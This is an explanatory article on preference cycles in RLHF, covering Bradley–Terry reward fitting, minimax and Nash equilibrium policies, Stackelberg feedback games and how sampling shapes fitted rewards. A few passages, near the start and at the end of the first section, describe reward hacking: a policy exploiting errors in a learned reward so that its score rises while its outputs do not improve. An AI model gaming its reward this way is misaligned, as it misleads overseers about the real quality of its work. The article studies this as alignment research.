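# Policy optimization when preferences cycle, and the exploitation of misfitted reward models

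## Preference cycles, reward models and policy optimization

A preference cycle is a set of options in which people prefer each option to the next and the last to the first, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles matter for language models because part of their training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons. Annotators, or another model used in their place, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single number, and adjust the language model until its responses score highly. These scores rank the responses from worst to best, so they cannot represent a cycle.

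RLHF is now one stage of training among several. When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers reward correctness directly. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon training recipe that puts most of these checkable stages early and RLHF last. They put RLHF last because it targets the open-ended quality of answers, which no program can verify, and because they consider the preference reward the easiest to exploit and a late stage gives the model less time to exploit it.

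### Where cycles come from

The oldest example needs nobody to be confused. Three people rank three options:

- person 1: A, B, C
- person 2: B, C, A
- person 3: C, A, B

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each individual's preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose that, of three people, persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, in 1785. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same construction for language-model responses, with three raters who each score consistently but whose averaged preferences form a cycle in which each response beats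 the next two times in three. Preference datasets pool many raters, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think the pooled preferences are unlikely to be transitive.

One person's choices can cycle just as the majority choices of three voters can. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who lets a student propose two meeting places at a time and always picks the nearer one. She teaches next to the alumni center on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Her aggregate choices cycle even though her preferences are not cyclic on any single day.

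A judge's preferences can also cycle even when nothing changes, if different attributes decide different pairs. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the standard example. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are noisy, so she treats a gap of three points or less as a tie and breaks it by experience. Suppose applicant A scores 120 and has six years of experience, B scores 123 and has four, and C scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because each pair is tied on intelligence and the first applicant has more experience. But she prefers C to A because C scores six points higher.

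A rater of chatbot answers could plausibly do this with accuracy and readability, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in human feedback. Before Tversky, May (1954) had predicted circular preferences wherever people choose on numerous criteria, in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*.

Researchers dispute whether individuals really do this. Tversky selected eight of 18 students because they seemed likely to choose by such a rule, and six of the eight then cycled over simple gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed his data along with those of more than 20 other studies and found most of it compatible with people having a consistent ranking at every moment but changing it from time to time. The dispute does not affect the three voters' cycle, which follows arithmetically from their rankings.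 How often real preference data cycle is a separate empirical question.

### The preference matrix and two examples

For a fixed prompt, each entry P(i,j) of the preference matrix P is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j. The two directions of a comparison add up to one, so P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1 and P(i,i) = 1/2. Response i "beats" response j when P(i,j) is above one half.

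One small matrix will serve as the running example. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time:

| Row against column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response. This matrix has none, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. If people preferred A to C instead, A would be the Condorcet winner and there would be no cycle. If a fourth response D beat all three, D would be the Condorcet winner, even though A, B and C would still form a cycle. Pooling evaluators' preferences can remove the Condorcet winner, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats as the Condorcet paradox.

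Consistent rankings alone could not produce these percentages. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. Averaged over any population of consistent rankers who all judge the same pairs, the three probabilities therefore sum to at most 2. This is a form of the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues use as their test of transitivity. Here the sum is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so at least one person in the population must have cyclic preferences. One in ten is enough. Suppose that four of ten judges rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, three rank them C, A, B, and one has cyclic preferences like Tversky's employer. Then eight judges prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A.

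The symmetric version of the example has one parameter instead of three. Each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, where a lies between 0 and 1/2:

P(A,B) = P(B,C) = P(C,A) = 1/2 + a.

At a = 1/2 the cycle is rock-paper-scissors. At a = 1/6 it is Condorcet's three voters, and for values up to 1/6 it can arise even when every voter ranks the responses consistently. The three responses are interchangeable in the symmetric version, so if a training method ends up favoring one, the cause is the method, its starting point or its sample of data.

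A language model does not commit to one response. It has a policy, a probability distribution over the responses it may produce for a prompt, written π. Comparing two policies means drawing one response from each and asking which one people prefer:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i) π′(j) P(i,j).

In the running example, a policy that answers A half the time and B half the time has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 of beating a policy that always answers C.

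### From comparisons to a reward

To turn comparisons into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It is the assumption that each response i has a reward r(i) and that

P(i,j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ converts a gap in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming a noisy judge who perceives each response's true reward plus a random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. This derivation treats disagreement as noise around a shared scale of quality.

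Fitting the reward means choosing the numbers that make the observed choices most probable. If y⁺ denotes the response that the annotator preferred in a comparison and y⁻ the other one, the loss to minimize is the negative log-likelihood,

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

summed over the comparisons in the dataset. A comparison adds little to the loss when the preferred response already has much the higher reward, and a lot when the order is wrong. Only differences appear in the formula, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and one has to fix the reward of some reference response before the solution can be unique.

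In practice r is a neural network that has to generalize from a sparse set of comparisons to responses nobody has rated. Theory often sets that difficulty aside. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider an idealized fit with unlimited data, in which every response gets a free number of its own. The loss for one prompt is then

L(r) = − E[P(i,j) log σ(r(i) − r(j))],

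where i and j are independent draws from a sampling distribution μ, the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison. Any failure that remains in this setting comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption itself.

With a cycle the assumption must fail, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Under Bradley–Terry, P(i,j) is above one half exactly when r(i) > r(j), so the cycle requires r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A).
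2. Chained together these give r(A) > r(A), which is false for every number.

Swamy and colleagues make this argument, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) states the same limitation for the probabilistic case. The same contradiction arises under any rule that makes the higher-scoring response win more than half the time, so replacing the logistic curve with another does not remove it.

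In the running example, an 80% win rate for A over B corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, about 1.39, and a 70% win rate for B over C corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. Bradley–Terry adds these gaps to get 2.23, which implies a 90% win rate for A over C, but the true rate is 40%. The loss still has a minimum despite this mismatch, and the fit still returns three numbers, which are passed to the next stage as usual.

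### From a reward to a policy

The next stage adjusts the policy to earn a high reward. Developers do not let it chase the reward without restraint, because the reward model is only a rough guide and the policy could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. They add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is typically the model as it stood before this stage. In the notation of *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the objective is to choose π so as to maximize

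E[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the sum over responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight τ sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. (Many papers write β for τ. Halpern and colleagues write β for 1/τ, which invites confusion.)

This problem has an exact solution:

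π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation, and its core is a single rearrangement. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

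The reweighting gets stronger as τ gets smaller. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by half a point, the optimal policy favors the higher-reward one by about 1.6 to 1 at τ = 1 and by about 148 to 1 at τ = 0.1. A small τ therefore means hard optimization, in which a slight difference in fitted reward determines nearly everything the model produces, whether that difference reflects a real preference or an artifact of the fit.

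Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which solves the formula above for the reward and trains the policy on the comparisons in one step. DPO has the same difficulty with cycles. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of r(y), so each response still has a single number, now computed from the policy.

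### What a cycle puts in question

When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the reward model fits well, a response with the single highest reward beats every other response. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, and lowering τ moves the policy toward it. If the top responses form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner for the policy to move toward.

Without a Condorcet winner, no single response is best, because for every response there is an alternative that people prefer. The remaining option is a policy that mixes responses, such as the minimax winner, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

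Developers often repeat the procedure, collecting new comparisons on the updated model's responses, or they drop the reward and train the model directly against its own samples. If something always beats the current favorite, each round could replace one favorite with the next, and training might never settle.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's score under the learned reward rises while its outputs, judged by human preferences, stay the same or get worse. A scalar reward must misstate at least one comparison in any preference cycle, which leaves an error that an optimizer acting only on the reward could exploit. Munos and colleagues list avoiding reward hacking among the potential advantages of optimizing preferences directly. It is harder to establish whether cycles in particular cause reward hacking, because reward models used in practice have many other sources of error. A calculation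 with three responses cannot show how much of the damage in a trained language model comes from any one source.

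## Why no single response is best when preferences cycle

Munos and colleagues treat preference as a game between two policies, which gives "best" a meaning even when every response loses to another. One player chooses a policy π, the other chooses π′, and people compare a response from each. The first player scores P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 and the other scores the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping their choices flips the sign of the score. The opponent stands for any alternative that people might compare the policy with, such as a competitor's model, the next version of the same model, or the response a user gets by asking again.

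A policy's exploitability is how far above one half the best counter-response's win rate against it lies:

E(π) = maxⱼ P(j ≻ π) − 1/2, where P(j ≻ π) = Σᵢ π(i) P(j,i).

Checking single responses is enough to find the strongest opponent, because the win rate of an opponent that mixes responses is an average of those responses' win rates and cannot exceed the largest of them. Exploitability is never negative, since a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. When it is zero, no opponent beats the policy. Some papers instead report the duality gap, which *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) defines as the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. The two rates add up to one, so the gap is twice the exploitability.

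### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy gives the same response i every time. Its exploitability is maxⱼ P(j,i) − 1/2, which is zero exactly when no other response beats i. If every response loses to some other, every deterministic policy has positive exploitability. That is the situation in the running example:

| Policy | Best counter-response | Counter-response's win rate | Exploitability |
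|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 60% | 0.1 |
| Always B | A | 80% | 0.3 |
| Always C | B | 70% | 0.2 |

If there are no exact ties, a response that loses to no other response beats them all, which makes it the Condorcet winner. An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player gains by switching to a different one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. The equilibrium is then unique, because the Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes gives another response.

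A cycle therefore doesn't necessarily make every response beatable, because a Condorcet winner may beat every response in the cycle, as response D did earlier. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the winner beats the three responses in the cycle only 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, but a policy that always gives the winner still has zero exploitability.

Conversely, if there are no ties, a finite set of responses with no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. Each response loses to at least one other, so we can start from any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the set is finite, this path must eventually return to a response it has already visited.

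Liu and colleagues extend this to larger sets by sorting the responses into tiers. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a cycle. An equilibrium policy gives only responses from the top tier, though not always all of them. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons, and a fourth beats one of them and loses to the other two at the same rate. All four form a cycle, so all are in the top tier. But the fourth wins only 4/9 of its comparisons with an equal mix of the other three, so the equilibrium policy never gives it.

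### The minimax winner

If policies may mix responses, there is always a policy with a win rate of at least 1/2 against every other policy. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee against every opponent. By the theorem, the opponent can hold the player to v, which guarantees the opponent 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so 1 − v = v, and v = 1/2. A policy with this guarantee is called a minimax winner. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, call it a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace the concept to Germain Kreweras.

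For a cycle of three responses, a simple rule gives the answer: each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is how far the winner's rate lies above one half. In the running example the margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C, and 0.1 for C over A. To derive the rule, write down each response's advantage over the mix π, meaning its win rate minus one half:

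- A: 0.3 π(B) − 0.1 π(C)
- B: 0.2 π(C) − 0.3 π(A)
- C: 0.1 π(A) − 0.2 π(B)

No response can have a positive advantage, or it would beat the mix. The average advantage, weighted by π, is zero because the mix ties with itself. So every response with positive weight must have an advantage of zero. All three responses have positive weight, because if the mix contained only two, the one that beats the other would also beat the mix, and the table above rules out a mix of one.

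Setting the three lines to zero gives π(A) : π(B) : π(C) = 0.2 : 0.1 : 0.3, so the minimax winner is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). Each response then wins exactly half the time against it:

- A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5
- B: 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5
- C: 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

The weights do not measure how good the responses are. C gets the most weight even though A is the hardest single response to beat. A beats B by a lot and loses to C by only a little, so the mix needs three times as much C as B to stop A from beating it. If A's win rate over B rose from 80% to 90%, A's weight would fall from 1/3 to 2/7, and C's would rise to 4/7. In the symmetric version of the example, all margins equal *a*, so each response gets a third of the weight whatever *a* is.

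### Fixed and changing opponents

Against the minimax winner, always answering A does as well as any mix. Something similar is true of every fixed opponent. If π′ does not change, each response i has a definite win rate P(i ≻ π′), and the win rate of a policy π is the average

P(π ≻ π′) = Σᵢ π(i) P(i ≻ π′).

Against a fixed opponent, a policy maximizes its average win rate by always giving the response that wins most often. If the opponent always answers C, that response is B, which wins 70% of the time. If the opponent gives A, B and C equally often, it is A, which wins about 57% of the time. A deterministic best response therefore exists however cyclic the preferences are.

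The problem arises when the opponent can change. C is the best response to always answering A, but once the policy switches to C, the best response becomes B, and then A again. Each new response beats the current one but loses to the next. A training method that optimizes against one fixed set of comparison responses avoids this problem, although its solution may still be easy to beat. Methods that look for the minimax winner, such as training a policy against copies of itself, do face this problem.

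### How often there is no Condorcet winner

Liu and colleagues calculate how likely cycles and Condorcet winners are when the labelers' rankings are random. They assume m ≥ 3 labelers, each with a strict ranking of all n responses, so no individual labeler's preferences are cyclic. The labelers draw their rankings independently from a Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ. A labeler picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each subsequent response in the same way from those that remain. The weights must stay between two positive bounds that don't depend on n. If all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture.

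Under these assumptions the majority preferences contain a cycle with probability at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Condorcet winners become rare more slowly. Their probability falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labelers this is 1/√n, so having a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times rarer. With an even number of labelers it is 1/n. Without a Condorcet winner the equilibrium policy must mix, and in the absence of ties it mixes at least three responses. The probability of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero if some labelers have arbitrary rankings, provided that more than half follow the Luce model.

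Cycles are much less common with few responses. Liu and colleagues simulated populations with random proportions of the six possible rankings of three responses and found cycles in about 6% of the populations.

The theorems depend on keeping the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses grows. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeler prefers i to j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λᵢ. If the responses are fixed and their weights differ, the majorities in a large enough panel will therefore follow the weights, and the cycles will disappear. The cycles in these theorems come from chance variation in a small panel, whereas Condorcet's cycle would remain if each of his three voters were replaced by an equally large group with the same ranking. The bounds on the weights also exclude prompts with one answer so good that it would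 remain the winner however many responses were added. The results are good evidence that a few labelers will produce cycles over many responses of similar quality, but they do not show that the preferences of a whole population usually cycle.

### A KL penalty on both players

The minimax winner above ignores the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues apply it to both players, so that one maximizes and the other minimizes

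P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, game theory's model of players who choose better options more often but not always. Both players use the same policy π* in equilibrium. Against that fixed opponent, each faces an ordinary reward maximization problem in which the reward of a response is its win rate against π*. The solution has the same exponential form as before:

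π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z.

The difference is that π* now appears on both sides.

With a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, so it mixes responses even when there is a Condorcet winner. It can also be beaten in comparisons that ignore the penalty. In the running example with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is about (0.437, 0.196, 0.366), and always answering A beats it 52.2% of the time. At τ = 1, the equilibrium is about (0.356, 0.320, 0.324), close to the reference, and always answering A beats it 56.4% of the time.

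The equilibrium condition limits how large this loss can be. For any counter-policy π,

P(π ≻ π*) − 1/2 ≤ τ [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)].

A counter-policy can therefore beat π* only by moving further from the reference than π* does. If it always gives one response y, its divergence from the reference is log(1/π_ref(y)). At τ = 0.01, a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times can beat π* by at most seven percentage points. A long response from a language model usually has a far smaller probability, so the bound guarantees little.

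### When the second player sees the first response

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different game, in which a leader gives a response and a follower sees it before giving its own. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits before another.

The follower only has to find the best counter to a response it can already see. In the running example, it counters A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader anticipates this and chooses the response that wins most often against its best counter. A wins 40% of the time against its counter, B wins 20%, and C wins 30%, so the leader always chooses A. This is the deterministic policy with the lowest exploitability, but it still loses 60% of the time because the follower has the advantage of moving second.

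Randomizing cannot help the leader, because the follower sees the response itself. The leader's win rate is a weighted average of 40%, 20% and 30%, so it cannot exceed 40%. In the more usual Stackelberg game, the follower would know only the leader's policy, and the leader could win half the time by committing to the probabilities (1/3, 1/6, 1/2).

Pásztor and colleagues prove that a deterministic solution always exists without KL penalties, though the leader may have several equally good choices. In the symmetric cycle, all three responses have the same worst case, so any distribution over them is optimal. If both players have a positive penalty, the solution is unique, but the leader randomizes again, reweighting its reference policy by the exponential of each response's score. The leader's own penalty forces it to randomize. Without that penalty, it can choose the response with the highest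 score, because the follower's reply gives each first response a fixed score.

The follower is also useful to someone who can ask for another answer. Suppose the cycle is symmetric and a user's favorite is A. Independent draws from the minimax winner include A with probability 56% after two tries and 70% after three. If the leader starts at random and the follower then revises each answer, the probability is 67% after two tries and 100% after three, because the revisions cover every response in the cycle.

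Pásztor and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, using a learned preference model to score the results. The leader's responses tied with those of a model trained toward the Nash equilibrium, winning 50.3% of comparisons, and the follower's revisions beat the leader's responses 60.5% of the time. When the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time, so training a model to revise made a difference. But a second attempt can improve an answer for reasons unrelated to cycles, and the experiment did not separate these reasons from the effect of cycles. In a larger run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower did better than the leader on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that approximates human preferences (45% against 35%), but followed checkable instructions less accurately (62% against 72%).

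*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) also uses a leader and a follower, but its follower searches for comparisons on which several preference models disagree, because a model's judgment is most likely to be wrong on those.

### Whether a model should randomize

The main argument for mixing responses is that any single choice from a cycle is arbitrary. Swamy and colleagues point out that if raters are split evenly between two options, noise in the data can decide which one an optimized policy gives almost every time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues make the same point about a three-way cycle in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). They think a uniform distribution would represent the raters better in that case.

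Mixing also makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of rater, one of which makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, where ε is small. The minimax winner's weights are 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε, so they change smoothly with ε. A policy that maximizes a fitted reward always gives one response when ε is slightly positive and always gives another when it is slightly negative.

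There is also a welfare argument for maximal lotteries. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about annotators who have different rewards but all choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Among rules that use only anonymous pairwise comparisons, maximal lotteries have nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss of average utility, and the guarantee extends to the version with a KL penalty. The loss can still be large, since the bound grows as the annotators' choices become less noisy.

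Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable where users need consistency and reliability. The guarantee is also limited because it applies only before the model draws an answer. Once the model has answered B, most people would still have preferred A, and someone who sees only that answer gets no benefit from the chance that the model would have given another.

Mixing only partly preserves minority preferences, though Liu and colleagues see it as a way to do so, especially on questions of opinion. If 51% of people rank A first, A is the Condorcet winner and gets all the weight, and the favorites of the other 49% get none. Even in a cycle, the weights do not match people's first choices. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. By the margin rule, the minimax winner gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, although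 B and C are each the first choice of 30% of people. A different payoff would not fully solve this. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth transformation of the preference probabilities makes the equilibrium policy match the population's preferences exactly.

Adding an exact copy of a response does not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is. Language models often produce near-copies by paraphrasing, so the lottery's weights may partly depend on which paraphrases happened to be among the candidates.

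Randomizing seems most defensible for matters of taste, such as which of several poems to write, where many users receive answers and none of the candidates is wrong. If a question has a correct answer, a cycle more likely reflects the raters' mistakes, and randomizing would spread those mistakes across users. For contested opinions, a model could instead present several views together or write a consensus statement, options that Halpern and colleagues mention. Either is itself a possible response, and if most people prefer it to each one-sided answer, it is the Condorcet winner even though the one-sided answers form a cycle.

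## What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when the data cycle

The usual training procedure fits a reward to the comparisons rather than computing a minimax winner. With unlimited data and a free parameter for each response's reward, we can work out exactly what the fitted reward is.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Let w(i,j) be the share of comparisons that involve the pair i and j. The loss is then a sum over pairs,

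L(r) = − Σ w(i,j) [P(i,j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + P(j,i) log σ(r(j) − r(i))].

Write Q(i,j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)) for the win rate that the rewards predict. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so a small increase in r(i) changes the term for i and j at the rate

−w(i,j) [P(i,j)(1 − Q(i,j)) − P(j,i) Q(i,j)] = −w(i,j) [P(i,j) − Q(i,j)].

The two sides are equal because P(j,i) = 1 − P(i,j). At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero for every response i, which gives the first-order condition:

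Σⱼ w(i,j) Q(i,j) = Σⱼ w(i,j) P(i,j).

The right side is the share of all comparisons that i wins, and the left side is the share that the rewards predict it will win. So the fit matches every response's total wins, but not necessarily its win rate against any one opponent, because overpredicting wins against one opponent can offset underpredicting them against another.

*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) credits Ernst Zermelo with proving that the likelihood has a single maximum and with a simple method for finding it. The method gives each response a strength, e^r(i), and repeatedly multiplies it by the ratio of that response's observed wins to its predicted wins. The strengths stop changing once the observed and predicted wins are equal.

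### The running example

Suppose developers compare the three pairs equally often. A's win rates against the other two responses add up to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. B's add up to 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and C's to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

B and C have the same total, so we can try a reward of zero for both. A then has the same predicted win rate against each, which must be 0.6 to give A's total of 1.2, so r(A) = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. B's predicted total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, as required, and so is C's. The rewards for A, B and C are therefore (0.405, 0, 0). Starting from equal strengths, Zermelo's method makes A 1.33 times as strong as the others after one step, 1.44 times after two and 1.48 times after three, approaching 1.5.

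| Comparison | Observed | Fitted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 0.2 |
| C over A | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |

The fit understates A's lead over B and turns B's lead over C into a tie. It also reverses the third comparison, predicting that A beats C 60% of the time when C actually beats A 60% of the time.

The rewards alone do not show the problem. A population that preferred A to each of the others 60% of the time, and was indifferent between B and C, would produce the same three rewards, and they would describe its preferences exactly.

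The errors are equal for a reason. Measure each error in the direction of the cycle, as in the table. The first-order condition for A says that its shortfall in predicted wins against B must cancel its excess against C, so

w(A,B) × error(A,B) = w(C,A) × error(C,A).

The condition for B links the errors on A–B and B–C in the same way. In a three-response cycle, the error times the sampling share is therefore the same for every pair, so equal shares give equal errors. In the symmetric version of the example, all three responses have the same total, so the fit gives them equal rewards, which contain no trace of the cycle, and each error equals a.

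### Rewards follow win rates against μ

If both responses in a comparison are independent draws from μ, the pair i and j comes up with probability 2μ(i)μ(j). Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive the first-order condition for DPO in this setting, and it is the same for a separate reward model. Dividing both sides by 2μ(i) leaves

Σⱼ μ(j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σⱼ μ(j) P(i,j).

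Including j = i does no harm, since it adds μ(i)/2 to both sides.

The right side is now i's win rate against μ. The left side is G(r(i)), where G(x) = Σⱼ μ(j) σ(x − r(j)). G is the same function for every response and is strictly increasing, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher win rate against μ. The proof does not use transitivity, so the result also holds for cyclic preferences.

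Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for uniform μ in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call the average win rate the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. In the running example, A's average win rate against uniform μ is about 57%, and B and C each have about 47%.

A regularized Bradley–Terry fit adds a small penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, a response that never loses has no finite best reward, because raising its reward always lowers the loss. The penalty doesn't change the order of the responses under uniform sampling, but it can under uneven sampling, because it pulls the rewards of rarely sampled responses more strongly toward zero.

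Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem by training a reward model on artificial choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number. An option at 0.8 or above is worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, so its average value is still its number. Option 1 has the highest average value, but its Borda count is 0.55, the same as option 0.45's. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than average value.

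They also trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model trained only on the helpfulness data did so on 52% of them, and one trained only on the harmlessness data on 4%. The intermediate rate is consistent with the theorem, but many other ways of averaging the two criteria would also produce one.

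The exact result requires several conditions, one of which is that the curve is logistic. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that with any strictly increasing curve, ranking by reward is the same as ranking by predicted total wins. But with most curves other than the logistic, the maximum-likelihood fit does not make predicted totals equal observed totals.

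The ranking also depends on the fitting method. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) uses a random walk that tends to move from each item to ones that beat it, and scores each item by the share of time the walk spends there. When Bradley–Terry holds, these scores give the same order as the Borda count. In the running example, the walk spends 42% of its time at A, 31% at C and 27% at B, so it gives different scores to two responses that the usual fit ties. The paper proves that the random-walk and Borda orders can conflict even when the preferences are close to a Bradley–Terry model.

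Real reward models also lack a separate adjustable parameter for each response. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the fit matches predicted and observed totals only for each feature, and the totals for individual responses can be far off. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear reward fitted this way can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. A large neural network is much more flexible, but the theorem applies to it only to the extent that it can adjust each response's reward separately.

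### One label per pair

The Borda order does not always put the Condorcet winner first. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) had already shown that models fitted to comparisons do not always follow the majority.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this failure matters less in practice because developers usually collect only one label per pair. Each observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's total is the number of opponents it beat, which social choice theorists call its Copeland score. A response that beats every other one has the highest possible score, so the fit ranks it first. For pairs with several labels, they suggest substituting the majority's choice, which gives the same guarantee. If the labels form a three-response cycle, all three responses get the same reward.

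The guarantee concerns the labels, though, and a single label is a noisy guide to what most people prefer. Suppose we draw one label for each pair in the running example. The labels form a cycle in 36% of draws. A is the clear winner in 32%, C in 18% and B in 14%, although the population has no Condorcet winner. A reward model that treats similar prompts alike will also average over many such labels, which probably moves its ranking back toward the Borda order.

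### How sampling determines the top response

The error times the sampling share is the same for every pair in a three-response cycle, so a pair that developers compare a tenth as often as another has ten times the error. The table shows the results for the running example when each pair in turn is the rare one, with the lowest reward set to zero.

| Rare pair | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Error on rare pair | Error on each other pair |
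|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 1.76 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 1.11 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

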